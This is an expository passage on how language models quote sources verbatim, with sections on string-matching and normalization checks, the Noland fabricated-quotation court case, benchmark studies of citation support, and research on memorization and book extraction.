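The threshold for accepting a match was 0.7. For the sentence about schools, the draft and the source share 13 of 15 distinct words, which gives 0.87, so the software restores the word "responsible".

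Suppose the model drafts "The shop will refund the full purchase price to your payment card." This scores 10 out of 12, or 0.83, against the whole key sentence, so the software inserts the shop's real wording. The merged sentence about postage is harder to repair. It scores 0.44 against the refund sentence and 0.50 against the store credit sentence, so the software should reject it. If the threshold were 0.45, the software would wrongly insert the store credit sentence word for word.

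A successful replacement guarantees wording from the source, as pointing does, but it requires generating a draft as well as searching the source. The commentary around the quotation can also be wrong. If the draft dropped the "not" from "This refund does not apply", it would still closely match the source, and the software would restore the word. But the model might already have written to the customer that clearance items qualify for a refund.

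### A comparison of the methods

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared three of these approaches in a framework called FullCite. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, had to answer questions from supplied documents and follow each claim with a document identifier and a verbatim snippet. The questions came from ASQA, which contains general questions with Wikipedia passages; BioASQ, which is biomedical; and ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields. The snippet scores in the table show how well the cited passages matched the passages marked as evidence, out of 100. For the last row, Gemma wrote an answer without citations, and search software then picked supporting sentences from the documents.

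| Method | Model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retyping under instruction | Qwen | 12.80 | 6.18 | 5.56 |
| Retyping under instruction | Gemma | 12.42 | 28.84 | 16.01 |
| Restricted decoding | Qwen | 55.11 | 17.35 | 27.23 |
| Restricted decoding | Gemma | 29.99 | 20.76 | 27.34 |
| Retyping, then repair | Qwen | 61.87 | 24.23 | 28.44 |
| Retyping, then repair | Gemma | 41.80 | 20.90 | 30.13 |
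| Search after the answer | Gemma | 75.07 | 16.83 | 32.70 |

Repair did at least slightly better than restricted decoding in every pairing of model and dataset. Both were usually far better than instruction alone, except with Gemma on BioASQ, where instruction alone scored highest of the three. Search after the answer, which involves no retyping, beat all three on ASQA and ExpertQA.

Restricted decoding forces exact wording, so its low scores came from citing the wrong passages, cutting them in the wrong places or leaving citations out. On BioASQ, which supplied five documents on average, the first two documents received 81.8 per cent of the citations under plain instruction and 83.9 per cent under restricted decoding. Forcing exact quotations therefore didn't make the models cite the later documents more often.

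The stricter methods also led to more refusals. If a citation was invalid, the system retried up to three times and, if it still failed, replied that it couldn't answer from the documents. On ASQA, it refused 56.6 per cent of questions under restricted decoding and 41.7 per cent with repair, compared with 0.2 per cent under plain instruction. The researchers suspect that some documents contained no explicit evidence to quote, which would make refusal the right answer. Larger models may choose passages better than these two. The evidence labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5.4-mini marked the passages for ASQA and ExpertQA before the researchers reviewed them by hand.

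## Checking a quotation against its source

A program that has the source can search the text for the quoted words, whatever method produced the quotation. The search catches errors that people and other models miss. In 2025, a California appeals court had to check quotations against their sources by hand.

### A court's check by hand

Sylvia Noland was appealing the loss of an employment case. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He didn't read the enhanced briefs before he filed them. The judges looked up the cited cases. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and the reply brief contained many more fabrications.

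Most of the cited cases exist, so searching for their names would have exposed only a few of the errors, and the judges had to compare the wording. Mostafavi quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" occurs in that decision. He also attributed two sentences about repeated motions for summary judgment to *Schimmel v. Levin*, which never mentions such motions.

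The opposing lawyers didn't alert the court, and they seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain them. His checks with other AI platforms didn't catch the fabrications either. It is unclear whether those platforms had access to the text of the decisions. Without it, they could check only whether a quotation sounded plausible.

The California Court of Appeal fined Mostafavi $10,000 and published its opinion as a warning. Less than three months later, another division of the same court published an order in *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025) about a different lawyer whose brief contained "numerous fabricated quotations".

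### Normalizing and searching

The warning in *Noland* is a useful test for a program that checks quotations. The judges wrote that no court filing should contain a citation that "the attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally read and verified". Suppose a model quotes those thirteen words correctly and the program has the text of the court's PDF.

A plain search fails anyway. In the PDF, a line ends after the first "the" and a page ends after "not", so the extracted text has line breaks inside the clause and a stray "3", the number of the next page.

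The program should *normalize* both texts before comparing them, which means removing differences that don't matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, a Johns Hopkins study of medical answers, put both texts into a standard Unicode form and into lower case. They also converted curly quotation marks and the various dashes to plain ones, reduced each run of spaces and line breaks to a single space, and removed reference markers, bullets and table markup. In the *Noland* example, these rules fix the line breaks but leave the page number. The program needs one more rule, such as deleting any line that contains only the next number in the page sequence. If N stands for all these changes, the test is then

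accept quotation q if N(q) occurs in N(source)

and the thirteen words pass.

Every normalization rule discards information, so it's best to use few of them. A rule that deletes stray numbers to remove page numbers could also delete a dose from a table. One common form of Unicode normalization turns 10² into 102. A match should start and end at word boundaries, because otherwise "able to pay" will match a source that reads "unable to pay". After finding a match, the program can display the source's original characters, so the user never sees the normalized version.

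Writers often shorten quotations with an ellipsis, and a plain search will reject those too. Under the Johns Hopkins rule, the program splits the quotation at each ellipsis and accepts it if the pieces occur in the source in the same order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two others.

This rule can pass a quotation that reverses the meaning. For example, a model could write "the attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has … personally read and verified". Both pieces occur in the opinion in that order, and the only word omitted between them is "not". The program would also accept "has … always … personally read and verified", because the rule ignores pieces as short as "always", which has six letters. A safer rule would require every piece to match, limit the length of the gaps, and show the omitted words to the reviewer. The weakness can't have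 affected the Johns Hopkins results much, since the ellipsis rule accounted for almost none of the quotations for most of the models, and the highest share was 7.3 per cent, for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Similarity scores and the missing "not"

If the program still has no match, it can look for the nearest passage. The usual measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of words that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For the first i words of the quotation and a stretch of source that ends at word j,

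D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if word i of the quotation is the same as word j of the source, and 1 if it isn't. Setting D(0, j) to 0 lets the quotation start anywhere in the source, and setting D(i, 0) to i charges for words that have no counterpart. The smallest value in the last row is the distance to the nearest passage.

Suppose the model drops "not" without an ellipsis and quotes the court as writing "the attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has personally read and verified". The edit distance in words is 1, the smallest possible for an inexact quotation, but the meaning is reversed.

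Some systems check quotations with a similarity score and a threshold, as the repair method in FullCite did. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging whether a research paper is new, uses the ratio

similarity = 2M ÷ T

where M is the number of matching tokens and T is the number of tokens in both texts together. Counting each word as a token, the clause without "not" scores 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Counted in characters, it scores 170 ÷ 174, or about 0.98.

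In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), models had to find the passage of a book that a critic had quoted. The researchers counted an answer as present in the book if it scored at least 95 out of 100 on a fuzzy match. They chose this threshold after inspecting outputs by hand, to allow for small typographical differences such as different quotation marks. The threshold is reasonable for judging whether a model found the right passage, but too loose for checking exact words. On the character version of the ratio above, any passage of 42 characters or more can lose a "not" and still reach 95. A passage of 1,000 characters can lose 95 of them, enough for a whole sentence. Normalization would have handled the quotation marks without allowing missing words.

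Another approach compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) describes a check for interview quotations that starts with a string search, then compares embeddings using a threshold of 0.80, and finally sends inconclusive cases to human coders. The human step is sensible, but a sentence and its negation are about the same thing and can have very similar embeddings, so a false quotation may pass the comparison and never reach a human coder.

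The program can list the words that differ from the nearest passage, but it should not count the quotation as verbatim. If a developer uses the same search as a training reward (see "Training a model to label reconstructed text"), a loose threshold would also reward the model for dropping the "not".

### Sorting the quotations that fail

A failed search doesn't always mean that the model invented something. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, sorted unmatched quotations into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. In the *Noland* example, the classes might look like this:

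| What the model put in quotation marks | Class | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "has not 3 personally read and verified" | Formatting | Display the court's own characters |
| "lawyers must read and check every case they cite" | Faithful paraphrase | Remove the quotation marks or insert the court's words |
| "has personally read and verified" | Invention | Remove it and recheck any claim that relied on it |

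Leaving out even one word counts as invention because it attributes to the court a statement it never made. The program should also return a separate result when it has only part of the source, since the quotation may be in the missing part.

Further normalization can identify many of the formatting differences. Telling a paraphrase from an invention requires comparing meanings, which takes a human or another model. The result of the check should then affect the answer. If no verified quotation supports a judgment that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, the system described in *OpenNovelty* automatically downgrades the judgment to "cannot refute".

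Kartáč and colleagues gave six models 67 questions based on queries to a real veterinary service, with up to ten research articles per question. The models had to follow every factual statement with an excerpt, an article identifier and line numbers. They produced 402 answers with an average of 31.5 excerpts each. The table shows the percentage of excerpts that count as valid under progressively looser rules.

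| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Anywhere in the source, ellipses allowed | Plus formatting differences | Plus faithful paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 95.2 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 59.5 | 62.2 | 85.5 |

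For five of the six models, fewer than 2 per cent of the excerpts remain unexplained in the last column. Most of their failures were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. GPT-5.4 scores much lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on exact matches, but it often used ellipses, and it scores slightly higher when the rule allows them. The exception, Mistral Small 4, paraphrased about 23 per cent of its excerpts and fabricated more than 14 per cent.

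The last two columns depend on sorting by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the six models tested. Its labels matched the researchers' on 89 of 100 excerpts. It correctly labeled about 16 of the 19 fabrications in that sample, so the true rates of fabrication may be somewhat higher.

### What the instruction asked for

A low verbatim rate may also reflect the researchers' instructions to the model. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, wanted a small model that a school could run offline to draft goals for children in special education. For each concern it found in an interview, the model had to give a quotation in the parent's own words. Chen and Ou counted a quotation as verbatim if it occurred in the transcript after they normalized the Unicode and removed all spaces.

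The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Breeze-7B, an open model adapted to Traditional Chinese, on 582 examples. Before fine-tuning, 7 of its 28 quotations were verbatim (25 per cent). Afterwards, 17 of 21 were (81 per cent). In both runs, software restricted the output to a fixed data format. Without that restriction, 21 of the fine-tuned model's 24 quotations were verbatim (88 per cent).

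The test set had only ten interviews, all synthetic. The fine-tuned model also produced fewer quotations, so the two models' percentages aren't based on the same passages. Chen and Ou ran the fine-tuned model on 55 more synthetic interviews, and 87 to 89 per cent of its quotations were verbatim. This makes the higher figure more credible for interviews of this type, but they didn't run the original model on the additional interviews, so the estimate of the improvement still depends on the first ten.

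The larger commercial and open models had no fine-tuning for the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 38 of 40 quotations verbatim and Llama-4-Maverick 34 of 36, but GPT-5.4 copied only 15 of 32 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview 13 of 32. When Chen and Ou ignored punctuation as well, the match rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini both rose to 59.4 per cent. All the models had received an instruction to draw concerns from the parent's own words, but it did not require exact copying. GPT-5.4 may have tidied the quotations because the instruction did not rule it out. The fine-tuned model had learned to copy exactly from training examples in which the quotations were exact.

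### Fourteen models and four medical guidelines

The Johns Hopkins researchers did ask for exact words, and they also tested whether those words supported the model's claims. Their sources were four American guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each of 74 subsections, GPT-4o-mini wrote one request for a fact, one patient scenario and one question about advising a patient, for a total of 222 questions. One model selected the relevant sections in advance, so all fourteen models answered from the same text. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to each claim.

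The evaluation ran as a sequence of checks. Software removed the quotations and split the remaining answer into sentences, and a model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim. Software then checked whether each claim had a quotation attached and whether the quotation occurred in the cited section, using the rules for normalization and ellipses described above. Finally, DeepSeek-V4-flash read the question, the claim and the quotations that had passed, and decided whether they supported the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it. The main result is

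certified claim rate = claims fully supported by verbatim quotations ÷ all claims

The second column of the table is a percentage of quotations, and the others are percentages of claims.

| Model | Quotations that passed the match rules | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
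| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 99.2 | 97.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.7 | 99.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 96.5 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 98.8 | 97.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 36.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 36.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| GLM-4.7-flash | 78.8 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2 | 36.3 | 13.2 |

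Eleven of the fourteen models attached a verbatim quotation to at least 90 per cent of their claims. Current models can usually copy a short passage when the source is open and the instruction is explicit. GPT-5.4 copied 94.3 per cent of its quotations character for character here, compared with 80.2 per cent in the veterinary test and less than half in the parent interviews. The three studies used different sources and languages, so the instruction can't explain the whole difference. But a verbatim rate clearly depends on the instruction and the match rule as well as the model.

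The match rule made a large difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of its quotations, 69.0 per cent matched: 44.8 per cent exactly, 23.9 per cent after normalization and 0.3 per cent under the ellipsis rule. More than half of its quotations would have failed a strict character-for-character test.

### Exact words that don't support the claim

Claude Opus 5 copied quotations almost perfectly, but they fully supported only 37.1 per cent of its claims. In one answer it wrote that a woman should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supports the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but doesn't include the 12-week starting point. Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition. Such additions accounted for 347 of the 401 claims that had a verbatim quotation but fell short of full support. In another 40, Opus 5 made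 a stronger recommendation than the source did. In nine it applied a statement to a wider group of people than the source did, and in five it turned an association into a cause.

DeepSeek-V4-flash searched the sections that Opus 5 had received for the unsupported details, and found a verbatim passage for 316 of 345 claims. Counting these passages raises the share of supported claims to 85.1 per cent. Opus 5 was therefore mostly quoting too little rather than inventing details. A doctor who sees only the claim and the quotation can't tell whether the quotation is incomplete or the claim is invented, and has to open the guideline, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

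The original instruction asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, Opus 5's rate of full support rose to 54.0 per cent. Quotations became about 27 per cent longer on average across the models, and their accuracy hardly changed. Opus 5 tends to write long sentences, which need more evidence, but this explains only part of its lower rate. Even for claims of under 25 words, its quotations gave full support 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.0 per cent for GPT-5.4.

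The 37.1 per cent figure is approximate. Two repeat runs gave about 43 per cent, and a different judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter with nearly every model. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand and agreed with the main judge on 91 and 89 per cent of them. The questions were synthetic and the guidelines contained the answers, so conditions were favourable. A fully supported claim may still be medically wrong, since the guideline may be out of date.

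Veterinary experts found a similar gap when Kartáč and colleagues asked them to compare claims with excerpts. The researchers had already removed passages whose excerpts didn't match the source, but the experts still judged almost half of the claims to be unsupported. Some of these claims matter more than others, so Kartáč and colleagues weighted each one by the harm it could do if it were wrong:

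score = 1 − Σ wᵖ(1 − v) ÷ Σ wᵖ

Here v is 1 if the excerpt supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the claim's potential for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. They set p to 2.426 so that the most dangerous claims would carry half the total weight if all five levels were equally common. An unsupported drug dose, at level 5, then counts about 50 times as much as an unsupported detail about a study's statistics, at level 1.

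An exact match can also be misleading if its context is ignored. In *Noland*, the judges printed several of the fabricated quotations to reject them, including a sentence about continuances that Mostafavi had attributed to a 1998 decision. A search of all California case law will now find that sentence, word for word, in a published opinion. Searching only the cited decision avoids this mistake, unless the brief cites *Noland* itself. The program will then report an exact match, and somebody has to read the next sentence, where the court explains that the language doesn't appear in the 1998 decision.

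Models are not yet reliable at that kind of reading. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave fourteen model configurations a passage from a legal document and the text it cited, and asked whether the cited text supported the passage. The models detected 93 to 100 per cent of the errors when Verma had substituted an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number, they detected 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. Some of the apparent misses may be correct, since a neighbouring page can support the same point and, in a small sample, legal analysts disagreed with 12 to 16 per cent of Verma's labels.

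If the passage contains a quotation, a program should search the cited page for it before any model judges the support, because a page that only covers the same topic won't match a string search. Verma found that models explicitly told to verify support on the cited page caught more of the wrong pages in court opinions, by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also rejected more correct citations.

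## What a model can recite from memory

All of these checks need a copy of the source. When no tool can open it and the user can't supply it, a model can quote only from its weights. Researchers have studied this kind of recall mostly because of copyright and privacy, but their results also help show which quotations from memory deserve any trust.

### Testing recall

*Extraction* tests memorization by giving a model the start of a training text and checking whether it continues with the original words. Researchers usually supply 50 tokens, or about 38 English words, and compare the model's next 50 tokens with the original.

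In the simplest version, *greedy* extraction, the software picks the most probable token at every step, so the model has only one possible continuation, which either matches the source or doesn't. This method misses a good deal of memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in the training data of Llama 1 13B, an early open model. The greedy continuation differs slightly from the novel and has a probability of 0.1477, while the novel's exact words have a probability of 0.1431. The passage therefore fails the greedy test, even though ordinary random sampling would produce the exact words about one time in seven.

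Probabilistic extraction measures the chance that a model will reproduce a passage word for word, without generating any text. Software runs the real passage through the model and multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each correct token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extracted if the product was at least 0.001. For a 50-token passage, one success in a thousand is good evidence that the weights hold the wording, but at that rate someone who asks for the quotation once will almost certainly not get it.

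*Near-verbatim* extraction also counts continuations that come close:

P(near-verbatim) = Σ P(v | first half), over every continuation v within ε edits of the original

The edits are the same as in edit distance, but in tokens instead of words, and ε is often 5. There are too many such continuations to add up all their probabilities, because replacing just one or two of the 50 tokens gives more than a trillion variants. The researchers keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of the final ones that are close enough, which gives a lower bound on the true total. For the *Gatsby* passage, this sum is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact words. Llama 1 13B therefore usually continues this passage almost correctly, but most of those continuations contain at least one small error.

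### The arithmetic of a long quotation

Suppose that every correct token has the same probability. The table shows how often a whole quotation comes out exact.

| Probability per token | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 28% | 8% | practically never |
| 0.90 | 7% | 0.5% | practically never |

A model that recalls each token correctly with probability 0.99 can probably quote a sentence exactly, but not a page. At 0.95, it would look very knowledgeable because it gets 19 tokens in 20 right, but it would still misquote a 50-token passage more than nine times in ten.

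In a real passage the probabilities are uneven, and a few tokens can determine whether the model reproduces it exactly. If 47 of the 50 tokens are certain and the other three have a probability of 0.1 each, the probability of an exact reproduction is 0.001. The uncertain tokens may well be where another wording would be just as natural, and a reader is least likely to notice a mistake there.

An extraction test is also easier than most requests for a quotation because it gives the model 50 tokens of the real text. Somebody who asks what an author wrote about free speech supplies none of the wording. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested models that only continue a text, not chatbots. Rates from such tests are better evidence of what the weights store than of what a user will get.

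### Exact words that the model only predicted

A model can also produce somebody's exact words without having memorized them, because some phrases are easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and from entries dating from after the training cutoff. The model got the next ten tokens exactly right for 7.54 per cent of the old passages and about 1.84 per cent of the new ones, which it can't have memorized. By this comparison, about 24 per cent of what looked like recall was due to predictability.

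The researchers also tried an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen quotation. It worked on Llama 2 13B for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It worked equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. The method therefore can't show whether Gretzky's line is in the model's weights.

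Their remedy is to score the passage in question and N similar passages that the model cannot have seen, and then calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

If a passage from the training data outscores 999 unseen passages, the p-value is 0.001, and predictability is a poor explanation for its score. For Llama 3.1 70B on books, the score needed to support a claim of memorization was sometimes as low as 10⁻²⁷ and never above 10⁻²¹. Over 50 tokens, 10⁻²¹ is an average probability of about 0.38 per token. That is well above chance, but nobody will ever see the model write the passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a text extractable only if the evidence of memorization is sound and the model is nearly certain to produce the text within a realistic number of attempts.

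When a model gets a famous ten-token phrase right, it may have recited the phrase from memory or predicted it. Either way, someone checking a quotation can't infer much about whether the model will get the next sentence right.

### Repetition, size and fame

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained their own language models to find out what makes a model memorize a text. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into a large web corpus, after removing documents that already contained them. They randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Outside such an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a model can recite a sentence because it appeared often in the training data or because it is simple.

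More copies of a text led to better recall, but with the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized less than models trained on 100 billion. The models with 8 billion weights memorized more than those with 1 billion, and needed fewer copies to do it. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model could no longer recite them. When they inserted the texts only during the last quarter, the model recalled more than one that had received them throughout training.

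A model can retain some information about a text that it can't recite. When the smaller training corpus contained four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-weight model trained on it gave the passage a measurably higher probability than unseen passages. A test that required the model to produce the words showed no difference between the copied and unseen passages until there were 16 copies.

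These counts don't carry over directly to commercial models. Llama 3's training data had 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the smaller corpus, so 16 copies in the smaller corpus would correspond to 2,400 in Llama 3's data. This is only a rough guide because larger models need fewer copies, but it suggests why a model is unlikely to recite a web page that exists in only one place.

Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data at the same rates, expecting online discussion of the popular books to help models recall them. The smaller models recalled both groups about equally well, and the larger ones recalled the popular books only slightly better. Fame probably helps mainly because it produces more copies of the text. A model could therefore describe a widely discussed but rarely quoted novel accurately without being able to recite it.

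The biographies support this distinction. The researchers trained some models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. Those models could still supply the personal details. At high repetition, the larger one was better at supplying them from a name alone than a model trained on exact duplicates. A model's extensive knowledge of a source is therefore weak evidence that it can quote the source.

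### Whole books and altered commas

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested whether 14 open-weight models had memorized passages from 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, which gave roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely, and it could generate a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from only the first few words.

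An average for all books would therefore be misleading for any particular one. A model also can't necessarily recite a text it was trained on. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data, and the greedy method reproduced 0.61 per cent of them exactly. Accepting up to five edits and a probability as low as 0.001 raised the share to 2.57 per cent.

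The same researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. The number of passages that met the looser standard rose from 240 for the model with 7 billion weights to 535 for 13 billion and 4,324 for 70 billion. For 1,606 of the largest model's passages, the probability of the exact wording was below the threshold, and the passage met the standard only when near matches were counted. In 1,289 of those cases, the exact wording had a probability of zero.

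The probability of an exact match can be zero because the software could choose only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If any token of the reference text fell outside those 40, the model could never reproduce the text exactly. In the most striking case, versions within five edits of the reference text had a combined probability of 0.863, so the model would write something very close to it at least 86 per cent of the time but never match it exactly.

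Most of the differences seem harmless. In one passage, the only difference is a space ("money— that" versus "money—that"), and the near match has a probability of 0.777. Others involve spelling, punctuation or small changes of syntax, perhaps because the training data contained several editions. But five edits are also enough to remove a "not", which could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Commercial models and the first chapter

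In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much of thirteen books they could recover from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only blocks of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94 per cent of each of four books: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

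| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they remember. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 per cent is weak evidence of how much it remembers of the rest of the book. All four models are more than a year old.

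*Harry Potter* was unusual even in this selection. The researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, but most of their experiments on books in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less. The output typically matched at least part of the first chapter and then often diverged from the book. With *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published after the models' training, they couldn't get even a rough match for the opening.

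After the output diverged from the original text, it often still described the right things. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the right characters in a snowy wood, as in the novel. The novel has "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood." GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees, tall and gaunt", and none of its output matched the novel closely enough, for long enough, to count as recovered. A reader who remembered the scene but not the sentences could easily accept it as the real text. The model doesn't mark where recitation gives way to reconstruction. The section "Whether a model can tell that it is reciting" discusses whether anything inside the model registers the change.

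Smaller slips are even harder to catch. In *The Catcher in the Rye*, Holden Caulfield says that old people can get "a big bang" out of buying a blanket. Grok 3 reproduced the surrounding sentences but changed "bang" to "kick", the more common idiom, which loses a little of Holden's voice. Ahmed and colleagues found that a long correct passage is good evidence that the model has memorized the book, but doesn't guarantee that the next word will be correct.

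### What is lost first

Each part of an academic reference is either right or wrong, so references show when a model has remembered only part of something. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without search access, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 17 described papers that don't exist, and 68 pointed to real papers but got some details wrong.

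Niimi used the number of citations as a stand-in for how often a record appears in the training data. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of that number. Based on a fitted curve, the model begins to shift from composing records to recalling them at about 90 citations. Every record in the nearly perfect group had at least 1,248 citations.

The second figure is not a guarantee. GPT-4.1 gave the correct title and first author but the wrong venue, pages and year for a paper with 12,218 citations, the one that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, a method of supplying a model with documents before it answers. Among the 68 partly wrong records, titles and first authors were the first details to become reliable as citations increased. Co-authors and journals began to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's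 explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in many places but rarely write out its page numbers except in a reference list.

Years showed no relation to citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a plausible year from the topic, but it may simply have copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023 to show the required format. All four erroneous records that Niimi prints as examples are dated 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the model's memory for dates.

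A paper's fame can also cause errors. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers wrote surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined these titles into "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which none of them wrote. It had been told to leave a field empty if it was unsure.

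This suggests that a model may quote a passage correctly without knowing where it appears. For example, a model that can recite Hall's sentence about free speech may still be unable to give its page numbers, 198 and 199. A correct quotation is therefore no reason to trust the page number beside it.

Models keep the subject of longer, less quotable texts but lose the wording. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on medical exam questions that have long been public. They gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. Even when they named the dataset and requested the exact text, only 10 of 2,160 attempts came close to the original wording. Without the dataset's name, 4 of 2,160 did. They counted a completion as close if it scored at least 0.75 on a measure of word overlap or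 shared 13 consecutive words with the original, so some of these may not have been exact.

In another experiment, the models saw only the answer choices and had to write the missing question. The best two produced a question that tested the same point as the original about a quarter of the time. They seem to have done this mostly by inference rather than memory. When the researchers had another model inspect 120 of the successful questions, it judged that 107 could be worked out from the choices and textbook knowledge, and it found no distinctive detail from any original. The instructions discouraged invented patient details, so this inspection might have missed some recall. The half-question test also suggests inference, and it is stronger evidence.

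### Scripture in many versions

The Bible exists in more copies than almost any other book, but their wording varies. A model that has learned several English translations has several competing ways to continue each verse.

In informal tests, now mainly of historical interest, eleven models from the time of GPT-4o recited a familiar Bible verse more reliably than an obscure one. Ten gave John 3:16 correctly in the New International Version, but only three gave Obadiah 1:16 correctly. For John 3:16, Llama 3.3 70B wrote "his one and only begotten Son", which combines "one and only Son" from the New International Version with "only begotten Son" from the King James Version. For Obadiah 1:16, Gemini 2.0 Flash got only the opening wrong, writing "As you have drunk" instead of "Just as you drank". Llama 3.1 8B produced a verse about the destruction of Tahpanhes, an Egyptian city that doesn't appear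 in Obadiah.

The models had more trouble with obscure passages than with long ones. Ten of the eleven reproduced all 23 verses of Romans 6 in the King James Version. That translation has circulated since 1611, so the training data probably contained many identical copies. All eleven could also give the reference for a verse about the earth being filled with the knowledge of God's glory. Each of these tests was a single question, which is far too little to rank the models. The errors do show that finding the right verse is easier than reproducing it, and that a model can mix two translations without any sign that it has done so.

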